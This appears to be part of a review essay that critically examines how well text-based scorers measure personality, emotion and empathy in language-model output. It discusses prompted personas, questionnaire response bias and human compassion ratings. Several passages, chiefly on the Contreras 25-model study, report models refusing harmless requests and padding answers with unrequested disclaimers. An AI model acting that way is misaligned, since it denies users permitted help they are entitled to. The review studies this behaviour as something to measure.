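The strongest results in this research are for detecting machine-written text. In the hotel study, Giorgi and colleagues trained a classifier on the 13 scores to distinguish machine reviews from human ones. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random machine review as more machine-like than a random human one, which is .50 for guessing. The classifier reached .966 against reviews by real guests and .925 against reviews that people had invented.

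An appendix gives results for just two numbers per review, word count and average word length. These reached .981 and .957, better than all 13 scores together. ChatGPT had been asked for 120 words and wrote about 137 on average, whereas people chose how much to write. A score can tell two groups apart by picking up any difference between them, so it need not measure personality to do so.

Varadarajan and colleagues ran one comparison that favored the trait models. They used random weights to reduce 10,000 word frequencies to 13 numbers, then clustered the texts on those numbers. Clustering on the 13 trait scores gave a higher F1 on every collection (.78 to .52 for English essays, .81 to .54 for movie reviews). The trait models' weights evidently combine words more usefully than random weights do. This is to be expected, because they were fitted to the writing of tens of thousands of people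 and so reflect real patterns such as formality, topic and slang, along with whatever they capture of personality.

The scores that best separated human from machine text were mostly those built without questionnaires, which suggests that the survey-trained scores contribute little. For movie reviews, the five behavioral linguistic traits alone had an F1 of .81, as high as all 13 scores combined, while the Big Five alone had .56 and empathy .55. Neither the Big Five nor empathy alone beat the .67 that comes from labelling everything as machine text on any of the nine collections.

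*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by keeping the authors the same and changing only the style. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini polished or rephrased texts by people who had answered psychological questionnaires, and the content hardly changed. In a related test on Reddit stories and scientific abstracts, rewriting generally made texts more alike in complexity. Significant reductions in variance ranged from 21 to 50 percent, although one combination of model and prompt slightly increased it.

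Sourati and colleagues then took classifiers trained on the original texts and ran them on the rewritten ones. The classifiers predicted the authors' traits less accurately than before. F1 for personality fell from .66 to .60, compared with about .51 for guessing. After rewriting, the classifiers also more often judged authors to be agreeable, open to experience, introverted, older and low in empathy. The shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation for agreeableness and more than one standard deviation for age.

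The writers' questionnaire answers were the same before and after the chatbot edited their essays. A scorer could therefore rate the same person as older, more agreeable and less empathetic just because they had asked a chatbot to fix an essay's grammar. When the same kind of scorer rates ChatGPT as more open than human reviewers, or less empathetic than BlenderBot, the scores may reflect only how polished the prose is.

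## Controlled tests: can a scorer recover the trait or emotion a model was told to express?

Chatbot text has no correct label, so some researchers use an instruction as the label. They tell a language model to write an angry tweet, or to write as an extremely talkative person, then run a scorer on the text and check whether the score matches the instruction.

A match depends on two steps. The language model has to express the trait in the text, and the scorer has to detect it there. If the instruction affects the score only through what the text expresses, and both relations are straight lines, the correlations multiply:

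r(instruction, score) = r(instruction, expression) × r(expression, score)

A correlation of .45 can come from a language model that follows instructions well (.90) and a mediocre scorer (.50), or from a model that follows instructions only moderately well (.50) and an excellent scorer (.90). Telling these cases apart requires a separate check on the text, such as ratings by readers.

### Ten emotions in English, five traits in Arabic

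Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, ran such a test with six language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Medium, LLaMA 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Jais, a model built for Arabic. Each model wrote 1,000 English tweets for each of ten "emotions": sadness, joy, anger, fear, surprise, disgust, trust, anticipation, sarcasm and irony. The prompt specified everyday topics and a typical human length, and banned the emotion's name and direct synonyms. Each model also wrote 100 Arabic texts for each of the Big Five traits under similar rules.

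Alsadhan fine-tuned BERT classifiers (AraBERT for Arabic) on human text, machine text or both, and tested each version on both kinds of text. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over all categories.

| Trained on | Tested on | Emotion, English | Personality, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Human text | .77 | .45 |
| Human text | Machine text | .18 | .54 |
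| Machine text | Human text | .21 | .51 |
| Machine text | Machine text | .77 | .83 |
| Both | Human text | .71 | .66 |
| Both | Machine text | .73 | .87 |

The emotion classifier trained on human text scored .77 on human text but .18 on machine text. Random guessing among ten equally common categories would score about .10. The classifier trained on machine text scored .77 on machine text, which shows that the machine-written tweets differ consistently from one instruction to another, but training on those differences helped little in classifying human tweets.

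Alsadhan interprets the results of training on human and machine tweets together as a sign that machine text adds noise, because both scores are slightly below .77. For scoring machine text, though, the more relevant result is that adding labelled machine tweets to the training data raised the score from .18 to .73. The classifier may have learned separate cues for each source, since another BERT classifier in the study told human and machine tweets apart with an F1 of .97.

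The personality classifier trained on human text scored higher on machine text than on human text, and the one trained on machine text did better than it on human text. These results don't fit the abstract's claim that both emotion and personality classifiers generalise poorly between human and machine text.

These personality scores are hard to compare because F1 depends on how common each trait is. Each machine text expresses one instructed trait out of five. A classifier that assigned every trait to every text would have a precision of .20, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of .33, so .54 suggests that some of what the classifier learned carried over to these texts. If half of the human authors counted as high on each trait, assigning every trait to every text would score .67 on their texts, well above the human-trained classifier's .45. In that case, the classifier had learned little about human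 personality.

The .54 is also hard to reconcile with the results for the six individual language models, which range from .29 for LLaMA to .53 for Mistral and average .44. The overall score could exceed all six only if different models did best on different traits. It is safer to say that personality scores didn't collapse on machine text than that they improved.

Alsadhan attributes the benefit of adding machine text to the shortage of labelled Arabic writing. The study had only 1,335 human texts for personality, compared with hundreds of thousands for emotion. Because it tests emotion only in English and personality only in Arabic, it can't show that personality carries over better than emotion.

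### Why the emotion classifier may have failed

Alsadhan's explanation is that language models express emotion differently from people, which would be a form of concept shift. Some of the word counts fit this. On LIWC's index of emotional tone, where high values mean positive language, texts labelled angry score 1 when written by people, 93 when written by GPT-4o and 94 when written by DeepSeek. Texts labelled sad score 1 when written by people and 96 when written by DeepSeek.

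The prompt might explain much of this difference. A writer told not to use "angry" or its synonyms can still write "Wow, another three-hour delay. Love this airline." A word counter finds "love" and no anger. The human texts seem to be full of direct statements of feeling, since those labelled angry, sad or afraid score between 98 and 99 on LIWC's index of personal disclosure. The classifier may therefore have failed because it learned from direct statements of feeling and then scored text that only hinted at feelings. Tweets that people wrote to the same prompt might have confused it too, but the study didn't include any.

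The labels also mean different things. Human texts carry the labels of the datasets they came from, while a machine tweet is labeled angry because Alsadhan's prompt asked for anger. No readers checked whether it sounded angry. The score of .77 within machine text doesn't show that it did, because a classifier can learn the wording that each prompt tends to produce. If GPT-4o often writes about spilled coffee when asked for anger, the classifier can pick the right label from the word "coffee". A thousand answers to one prompt also probably contain many near-repeats, some of which will be in both the training and test data.

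Classifiers can also take a shortcut on human text, because the irony examples come from one dataset, the sarcasm examples from another, and most of the rest from two much larger datasets. A classifier can do well on irony by recognising the topics and formatting of the irony dataset. This would raise its score on human text but not on machine text, so part of the drop from .77 to .18 may be unrelated to emotion.

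Another problem is that none of the listed human datasets has a label for disgust, trust or anticipation. A classifier that had never seen those labels would score 0 on all three, so its average across all ten emotions would be only .70 even if it were perfect on the other seven. Yet Alsadhan reports that the human-trained classifier reached .75 on GPT-4o's disgust tweets, and also gives LIWC scores for human disgust and anticipation. Alsadhan presumably used another source of human text that the paper doesn't list.

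GPT-4o averaged .14 over all ten emotions, so apart from that .75, the other nine average only about .07, which is below guessing. No language model stood out on joy, anger, fear or surprise, although there were plenty of human examples of these emotions. Whatever the cause, the study is good evidence that a classifier can work well on human text and fail on machine text, but much weaker evidence about how language models express emotion.

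### Social media posts with an assigned personality

The strongest evidence that scorers trained on human data can work on machine text comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues described characters to four language models (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) and had the models write social media updates as those characters.

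Each description combined a short biography with adjectives for one Big Five trait. "Silent" and "talkative", for example, mark low and high extraversion, and words like "a bit", "very" and "extremely" set the strength. Five traits at nine levels each, combined with 50 biographies, made 2,250 descriptions. The researchers scored the updates with Apply Magic Sauce, a tool built on data from people that estimates personality from text. They also had the language models answer a 300-statement personality questionnaire with the same descriptions.

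The text scores followed the instructions closely. Serapio-García and colleagues measured this with Spearman's ρ, which correlates ranks instead of the scores themselves. The four models' average ρ ranged from .68 to .82. For GPT-4o, ρ ranged from .74 for neuroticism to .89 for agreeableness. The lowest value for any model was .47, for Flan-PaLM's openness.

The text scores also had an average correlation of .67 with the questionnaire scores. The researchers cite an average of .38 for people, which is also the average of Park and colleagues' five correlations for Facebook users. The researchers conclude that questionnaire answers predict a language model's behaviour in a practical task better than they predict people's.

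This conclusion goes too far, because the same description produced both the answers and the updates. If the instructed level correlates at .90 with the answers and at .75 with the text scores, the answers and text scores will correlate at about .90 × .75, or .68, with no other connection between them. These are round numbers, but the published ones are similar. For eleven of the twelve models that took the questionnaire under instructions, the average correlation between instructed level and answers was at least .80. An agreement of .67 is about what we would expect if the questionnaire and the updates shared only the prompt.

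Extreme characters help as well. Correlations rise when the people or characters in a sample differ more. If the spread grows by a factor u and the typical error stays the same, a correlation of r becomes

u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Doubling the spread would raise a correlation of .38 to about .63. It's unclear how much wider spread contributed to the .67, because only 450 of the 2,250 characters had adjectives for any given trait. The effect matters more for the correlations with instructed level, which use only those 450 characters. Their levels are spread evenly from extremely low to extremely high, and few real people are at either extreme.

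The language models were also told to be, for instance, extremely cooperative, whereas people don't post on Facebook to display their agreeableness. The adjectives in these instructions may explain much of the match between instructed and scored traits. A model prompted with "extremely anxious" will readily write about being nervous, and people who use such words tend to score high on neuroticism. Flan-PaLM's most frequent words at the highest neuroticism level included "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous", and at the lowest level "happy", "relaxing" and "wonderful". Researchers could measure how much of the match depends on such vocabulary by deleting the adjectives and their close synonyms from the updates and rescoring them.

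The result still shows that a scorer built on human data can put machine text in roughly the right order. It held for all five traits and for models from four families, so a peculiarity of one chatbot can't explain it. But the conditions were close to ideal. The language models wrote the kind of text researchers usually use to develop such scorers, the characters were often extreme, and the models could use the adjectives. Alsadhan's test was harder because it banned naming the emotion. A customer-service chat would be harder still, since its vocabulary depends mostly on the customer's problem.

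### Life stories based on real people's answers

A newer experiment, *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026), used long descriptions of people instead of single adjectives. It started with 290 people who had answered a 60-item questionnaire on honesty-humility and five traits that resemble the Big Five. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a description of about 1,000 words, with examples of how such a person behaves. GPT-4.1 then played the person in a life-story interview with 24 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview, about 8,000 words long, and filled in the questionnaire for the character.

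The recovered scores correlated with the real people's answers at .75 on average, ranging from .68 for conscientiousness to .83 for extraversion. When people take a longer version of the questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, the typical correlation is .89. Results were similar with other language models as writers and scorers. Scoring the 1,000-word descriptions directly gave a correlation of .88, so most of the loss happened in the storytelling.

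Wigler and colleagues checked whether the scorer was just recognising questionnaire items in the stories. For every pair of sentence and item, they divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two together, and no pair scored above .7. This rules out near-copies but not paraphrases. In another check, one model removed the biographical details, then other language models read a story and chose the matching personality description from five. Two of them were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

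The stories clearly carry information about the questionnaire answers, but the writer and the scorer may share conventions about how personality appears in a story. Suppose language models have all learned from similar text that an agreeable character forgives an old friend and a conscientious one keeps lists. If the writer shows agreeableness through a forgiven friend and the scorer rates that story as agreeable, the correlation would be high even if real agreeable people told no such stories.

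Two scorers from different companies made almost the same errors, with a correlation of .994 between their patterns of bias, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Wigler and colleagues also cite a correlation of about .40 for a model fine-tuned on real people's life stories. For the real conversations of 248 of their own participants, the correlations were only between .05 and .42, depending on the trait. Those conversations lasted three minutes, so this last comparison isn't entirely fair. The researchers acknowledge that all the language models learned from English web text and that the researchers had no life stories from the participants themselves.

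Wigler and colleagues also tried to connect the stories to real behaviour. Language models rated ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, in both the stories and the participants' conversations. They report weak but significant correlations for nine of the ten features, from .13 to .27, but only five were significant at the .005 threshold they set for ten tests. Shared biographical facts could also have contributed to these correlations, because the descriptions behind the stories included facts from the same conversations. A participant who talked about an illness could get a story about illness, and both would rate high on vulnerability.

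Human readers, or a scorer built without language models, such as the Facebook regression, would provide a useful check on shared conventions. If they recovered the traits about as well as Claude did, the signal would at least not be something only language models can detect. Asking participants to tell their own life stories would be more informative, because it would show whether the conventions are true of people.

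### When the writer and the scorer learn from the same labels

The connection between writer and scorer is more direct when researchers train both on text with trait labels. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *PsychAdapter*, built a small add-on that lets a language model take trait scores as numerical input. They trained it on tweets and blog posts, using an existing personality model based on Facebook topics to assign the labels. The training maximises

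p(text | scores) = p(word 1 | scores) × p(word 2 | word 1, scores) × …

where the scores are themselves estimates from the text. The add-on therefore learns to run the personality model backwards. Asked for extraversion three standard deviations above average, it writes what the personality model would score as very extraverted. The published examples are about parties and getting drunk with friends, while the introverted ones are about computers and books. Those are the associations that Park and colleagues found on Facebook.

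Grading this text with the same personality model would show only that the add-on had learned to imitate that model. Vu and colleagues instead asked two psychologists with doctorates to sort groups of five texts into low, neutral and high. The psychologists, who didn't know the settings, got 87.3 percent right on the Big Five, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better in a similar comparison. The psychologists' result is evidence independent of the personality model that the text expresses the intended traits. It is also modest evidence for the Facebook model, since experts recognised traits such as extraversion as that model represents them. But the settings were extreme, since only about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average on a bell curve.

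Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, did use a classifier as the grader. They started with 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with Big Five scores and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 for each trait to complete posts in a high or low style. They then used these copies to steer a larger model as it wrote 100,000 short dialogues. At each step, Li and colleagues combined the numbers that the two models gave each possible next word:

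combined = larger model + 0.5 × fine-tuned model

The fine-tuned copies were checked with a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same collection of posts. It classified new posts by whether they had the intended trait level. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Posts | Intended level recognised |
|---|---|
| Real posts kept out of training | 93.8% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3, continuing from five given words | 80.4% |
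| GPT-4o-mini, continuing from five given words | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, writing a whole post on a given topic | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning, writing a whole post on a given topic | 78.2% |

The comparison on five given words favours the fine-tuned model, because it was trained on the same posts used to train the classifier to tell "high" from "low". Suppose the labels treated every mention of chemistry as introverted. The fine-tuned model would learn to mention chemistry when asked for an introvert, and the classifier would learn to score chemistry as introverted, so the two would agree even if readers saw nothing introverted in the text. GPT-4o-mini might write a convincing introvert without mentioning chemistry and fail the test. Its disadvantage nearly disappeared when it could write whole posts.

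The classifier's 93.8 percent accuracy on real posts is suspiciously high. Even a model whose predictions correlate at .40 with questionnaire scores, about the level Park and colleagues reached with people's whole posting histories, would put only about 68 percent of people from the top and bottom thirds on the correct side of the average. A single post contains far less information. Li and colleagues describe the labels as the trait scores of the people who wrote the posts, but another text model may have computed them from the posts, as in Vu and colleagues' work, from which Li and colleagues took the dataset. The classifier would then be reproducing that model's scores instead of predicting anyone's questionnaire answers.

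By contrast, a new classifier of the same type was right only 50 to 60 percent of the time when trained and tested on essays by students who had answered a questionnaire. Li and colleagues conclude that the essays are a poor test because they are longer and more reflective than Facebook posts. That may partly explain the low accuracy, but a type of classifier that works on one set of labels and barely beats guessing on actual questionnaire results provides weak evidence that generated text reflects human personality.

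Human judgements give the generator better support. Two graduate students compared its posts with GPT-4o-mini's continuations and judged the generator's posts more expressive of the intended trait in 79 percent of cases and less expressive in 19 percent. When they compared the generator's posts with whole posts on a given topic, the figures were 67 and 14 percent. The classifier had found almost no difference in the second comparison, and for agreeableness it had scored the topic posts higher. The generator's advantage therefore isn't purely a product of circular grading, but the classifier measured its size poorly.

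Li and colleagues also point out that questionnaire tests can be circular. Prompts that describe a trait with a list of adjectives often use the same words as the questionnaire items, so a model told that it is "talkative" can agree that it is talkative just by repeating its prompt. Li and colleagues therefore left such prompts out of their main comparison. The same objection applies to the questionnaire scores in Serapio-García and colleagues' experiment.

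### Text written without an instruction

All these experiments test whether a scorer responds to a style that someone asked for. Most published chatbot scores come from text for which nobody specified a personality, where the differences are much smaller. A scorer that detects the large differences in these experiments may still miss those smaller ones. Vu and colleagues tested smaller steps by generating text at five levels, 1.5 standard deviations apart. Claude identified the level correctly about three times in four for the Big Five, compared with one in five for guessing. Varadarajan and colleagues found that ordinary chatbots' scores tend to bunch together, so even these steps are large compared with the gaps between those chatbots.

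Wigler and colleagues also had three language models tell life stories without giving them a personality description. Claude Sonnet scored the narrators between 4.4 and 4.8 on honesty-humility, compared with an average of 3.4 for the human participants. Repeated runs gave similar results, with standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.19 for each model. The pattern could come from the models that wrote the stories or from the model that scored them. Wigler and colleagues describe these scores as the personality that the scorer attributes when there is no signal.

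The same three language models also answered the questionnaire directly. On emotionality, which covers anxiety and sentimentality, their answers scored between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 5, but their stories scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher. For the 290 real people, the researchers could compare a story's score with the answers it was based on. For the models' own scores, there was no instructed level to compare against, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the questionnaire or the stories gave the more accurate estimate.

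## Do the scores agree with human raters, self-reports and behaviour?

When a chatbot's questionnaire answers and its stories produce different scores, researchers need a criterion independent of both to tell which score is more accurate. Running more scorers on the same text can't show this. The choice of criterion determines what kind of claim the evidence can support.

Human ratings, self-reports and behavioural tests measure different things, so they can disagree about a chatbot even when each is accurate. Suppose a company wants to check a score for how cautious its chatbot is. If people rated the chatbot's replies for caution, their ratings would show how cautious it seems. If the chatbot filled in a questionnaire, its answers would show how it describes itself. If the company sent it a thousand harmless but unusual requests and counted the refusals, the count would show how it responds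 to requests of that kind. A chatbot that refuses almost none of them but surrounds every answer with warnings might seem timid to readers and still describe itself as bold.

In people, text-based scores, human ratings, self-reports and behaviour usually agree to some extent, so psychologists can use one to check another. Researchers need to test whether they also agree for language models.

### A comparison of 25 language models

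*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared human ratings, self-reports and behaviour. Earlier studies had found that models' answers to human personality questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly, but possibly only because human traits are the wrong thing to ask a language model about. Contreras therefore wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times.

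Factor analysis, which groups statements that respondents tend to answer alike, produced five qualities. Responsive models adapt to the user; deferential ones stay within the task and withhold judgement; guarded ones are cautious and refuse ambiguous requests; bold ones are original and opinionated; and verbose ones add preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help. The questionnaire did very well on standard internal checks, with reliabilities of .93 or higher.

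Contreras sampled behaviour by having each model reply five times to each of 20 everyday prompts, for a total of 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five qualities. Three LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the full set, except that no judge scored replies from its own developer's models. The table shows how each pair of measures correlated across the 25 models.

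| Quality | People and LLM judges | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .59 | .18 | .53 |
| Deference | .25 | −.10 | .14 |
| Guardedness | .63 | −.14 | −.11 |
| Boldness | .55 | .10 | −.11 |
| Verbosity | .53 | .40 | .20 |
| Average | .51 | .09 | .13 |

People and judges agreed moderately well about how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to people's ratings. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded.

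Noise in the human ratings can't explain such low agreement. The ratings of guardedness had a reliability of .62, so a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at up to .79, the square root of .62. With only 25 models, the correlations for single qualities are imprecise, and verbosity's .40 is compatible with anything from −.18 to .70. The average correlation of .09 has a narrower range, from −.07 to .18, which rules out even moderate agreement overall.

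The questionnaire's results also differed between item formats. Contreras wrote some items as statements to rate and others as scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. A reliability above .93 therefore shows that models answer a certain kind of statement consistently, but not that their answers carry over to another format, let alone to conversation.

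Serapio-García and colleagues found a correlation of .67 between questionnaire answers and text scores, but the same character description had shaped both. Contreras assigned no characters, so these results don't necessarily conflict with that correlation.

Contreras also compared the ratings with simple counts of words and phrases, which work like a small lexicon. The number of disclaimers in a model's replies correlated at .41 with people's verbosity ratings, so that count partly measured what it was meant to. The count of refusal phrases did much worse. It correlated at −.42 with people's ratings of guardedness, so models that used more refusal phrases tended to seem less guarded. Perhaps guarded models tend to give vague answers or send users to a professional, neither of which requires a refusal phrase.

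The same list correlated at .39 with the models' own reports of guardedness. That correlation could be due to chance, but a researcher without human ratings might have concluded from it that both measures worked.

The judges' verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. An LLM judge of verbosity may therefore add little to a word count. However, the gap between judges and people is probably smaller than it looks, because people's ratings had a reliability of only .31, which limits any correlation with them to about .56. Dividing .44 by this limit gives .79, so people may also rely heavily on length.

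For responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with the judges (.53) than with people (.18). If a single shared quality explained all three measures, self-reports and human ratings should correlate at no less than .53 × .59, or about .31. The shortfall suggests that judges and self-reports share something that people don't respond to, such as a common idea of what a good assistant sounds like. With 25 models, the shortfall could also be due to chance. Even so, Contreras sensibly recommends validating judges against people rather than against other language model output.

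### Can a questionnaire serve as the criterion?

Researchers who score chatbots for agreeableness would more naturally use an established Big Five questionnaire. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave one to 244 models from 49 families. The original human items weren't suitable for language models, but adapted items could be. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable in the models' answers, with correlations of .92 or more, whereas a person can be conscientious without being extraverted. Comparisons of models before and after instruction training suggested that the training pushes scores towards socially desirable answers.

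Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, investigated why the models' answers differ at all. They gave 56 language models a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. The questionnaire mixes "high" statements such as "Have a soft heart" with "low" ones such as "Insult people". A respondent's answers can reflect the trait, but also a response bias, a habit of choosing high or low numbers whatever the statement. On a five-point scale, the average answers are

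average on "high" statements = trait level + bias

average on "low" statements = 6 − trait level + bias

A respondent with an agreeableness level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the "high" statements and 2 on the "low" ones. A respondent with a level of 3 and a bias of +1 averages 4 on both. On the "high" statements alone, the two would look equally agreeable.

Across many respondents, differences in the trait push the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias push them in the same direction. For agreeableness, the two averages correlated at −.69 among people and +.61 among language models. If ρ is this correlation, the share of the differences that comes from bias is

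share due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

This gives a share of about 16 percent for people and 81 percent for the models. Across all five traits, the shares ranged from 9 to 16 percent for people and from 81 to 90 percent for the models.

The effect on a questionnaire score depends on the mix of statements. After the usual reversal of the "low" statements, the formulas imply that

score = trait level + (1 − 2p) × bias

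where p is the share of "low" statements. With none, the whole bias enters the score, and with half it cancels out. Between 40 and 60 percent of the statements for each trait in the 300-statement questionnaire are "low", so at most a fifth of the bias remains in its scores. The problem is much worse for one-sided questionnaires, where a model's habit of choosing high numbers can pass for a trait. Meyer and colleagues found that scores on such questionnaires looked highly reliable and that the reliability fell to around zero on balanced ones.

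Results from larger models offer some support for treating questionnaire scores as meaningful. Most of the 56 models were open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and five gave the same answer to every statement. The ten proprietary models were less biased, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their bias was no greater than the median person's. Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models with two personality questionnaires and 11 related tests. According to Contreras's summary, trait scores for the largest instruction-trained models correlated at about .80 to .90 with established human measures. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated testing reveals stable information about individual models, though the amount varies with the trait and the language. It describes the validity of human tests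 for these systems as provisional.

Part of this disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the prompts, so their results mainly show that a large model answers two questionnaires consistently when it plays a given character. Meyer and colleagues compared models in their default state. A model can play both agreeable and disagreeable characters convincingly even if it differs little from other models when given no instructions. Stable scores aren't enough to show that models differ in personality, because response bias is also fairly stable and could help to identify a model.

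Tosato, Helbling and colleagues asked models the same questions in 250 different orders (*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*). Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewording the items to suit language models didn't help. Jung et al. (2026) found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't match their behaviour in practical tasks and sometimes pointed in the opposite direction (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*).

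A questionnaire is thus a reasonable way to check whether a large model has taken on an assigned character. It is a poor way to validate the personality score of an ordinary chatbot's text. The questionnaire and the score might agree because the chatbot tends to sound like a good assistant in both its answers and its other text, or disagree because the questionnaire is flawed.

### Readers who find AI replies more compassionate

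Human raters have judged ChatGPT very differently from Giorgi and colleagues, who claim that it lacks empathy. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 participants read short descriptions of good and bad personal experiences, each with one reply by ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and one by a person. In two of the four experiments, the human writers were volunteers at a crisis hotline. Participants rated whether each reply reflected the emotional state of the person in the description, was compassionate and was impersonal (which counted against it).

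ChatGPT's replies got higher compassion ratings in all four experiments, including when participants knew which replies were ChatGPT's. The comparison somewhat favoured ChatGPT, because the hotline volunteers had trained for telephone calls, not written replies. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a meta-analysis, pooled 13 studies of ChatGPT and also found higher empathy ratings for it than for professionals, by .87 standard deviations on average. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, a random ChatGPT reply would be rated higher than a random professional's reply about 73 percent of the time. The studies used only text, and the raters weren't the patients.

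The word "empathy" causes trouble here because it can mean several things. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) separates cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels), emotional empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (wanting to help). In the first experiment, 641 participants used a five-point scale to rate relationship advice from a pool of 50 texts by humans and 50 by GPT-4.

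GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice on cognitive empathy (4.08 to 3.56) and motivational empathy (4.23 to 3.92). On emotional empathy, where participants judged whether the author seemed "to experience similar emotions or situations", the human texts scored slightly but not significantly higher. Ordinary chatbot replies might do worse on emotional empathy, because GPT-4 had been instructed to sound human and the researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human.

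ChatGPT can therefore score below BlenderBot on a regression's measure of empathy and still get higher compassion ratings from readers than a hotline volunteer, without either measurement being wrong. The regression estimates questionnaire answers about sympathy, and it was used to compare ChatGPT with two other chatbots. The readers judged whether replies showed understanding and concern, and they compared ChatGPT with people.

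The ratings support a stronger conclusion than the regression score does. They are direct evidence that many readers find ChatGPT's written replies compassionate. The regression score would be evidence that ChatGPT lacks empathy only if low scores went with something missing from its replies or conduct, which nobody has shown. ChatGPT may well lack empathy in the sense that it has no feelings to share, but neither method tests that.

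Different parts of a reply affect different reader ratings. For *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, Xu and Jiang (2024) had raters judge messages from conversations between customers and human support staff. Messages that expressed sympathy scored higher than other messages on perceived sympathy (3.48 versus 3.04) but not on perceived helpfulness. The reverse was true of messages that answered a question. A scorer based on sympathetic phrases would not measure whatever makes those answers feel considerate.

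Ratings also depend on who readers think wrote the text. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes experiments in which all participants received AI-generated replies to their own emotional experiences, and those who thought a person had written the reply found it more empathic. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that readers commonly give AI text higher ratings but also commonly lower their ratings when they think an AI wrote it. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, though, the authorship label made no significant difference.

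People can rate a machine's replies as more empathetic and still prefer to hear from a person. *The AI Empathy Paradox* summarises four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues in which participants chose between a reply from a person and one from ChatGPT before seeing either. They chose the person 57 to 62 percent of the time, yet rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic. A developer who wants to know which service people will use needs to measure choices as well as ratings.

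### Checking scorers on machine text

To test whether a scorer captures readers' impressions, researchers can have people rate some of the same machine text. *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots in response to temporomandibular dysfunction* includes a small test of this kind. Experts rated three chatbots' answers to questions about a jaw disorder from 0 (no empathy) to 2 (high empathy), and a BERT-based empathy detector scored the same answers. Where the detector gave a 0, the experts often saw moderate empathy, and in one case high empathy. A study that used only this detector would have underestimated how empathetic the experts found the chatbots.

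*A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that EPITOME, a widely used empathy detector, sometimes relies on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that", regardless of the rest of the conversation. It could therefore give a high score to a program that answers every sad message with that sentence, and a low score to a medical answer that addresses a patient's worry in other words.

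In *ER-EDF*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three automatic scores while developing a method to make voice assistants more empathetic. People heard or read pairs of replies and chose the more empathetically appropriate one, and the researchers checked whether each score favoured the same reply. Two of the scores, Emo-BERT and Emp-BERT, measure how similar a reply is to a reference reply that a language model wrote for the same point in the conversation. The third averages word weights from an empathy and distress lexicon, so it works much like the survey-trained regressions.

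| Score | Favoured the same reply as people | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Emo-BERT | 75.5% | .25 |
| Emp-BERT | 75.0% | .11 |
| Empathy word list | 68.5% | .04 |

Jin and colleagues take the agreement rates as confirmation that the scores are valid stand-ins for human judgement. The correlations, which account for how strongly a score favours one reply, give much weaker support, because only Emo-BERT's was clearly above zero.

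The agreement rates may be high for an uninteresting reason. In the paper's main evaluation, people preferred the new method's replies to the ordinary ones about 80 percent of the time. If the pairs in this test came from that evaluation, a rule that always chose the new method would have agreed with people about 80 percent of the time, more often than any of the three scores. Even a scorer that favoured the new method in a random 90 percent of pairs would have agreed with people in

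.90 × .80 + .10 × .20 = .74

or 74 percent of cases, without any ability to tell a good reply from a bad one. Agreement rates like these could be enough to show which method is better on average, but not which of two particular replies is more empathetic.

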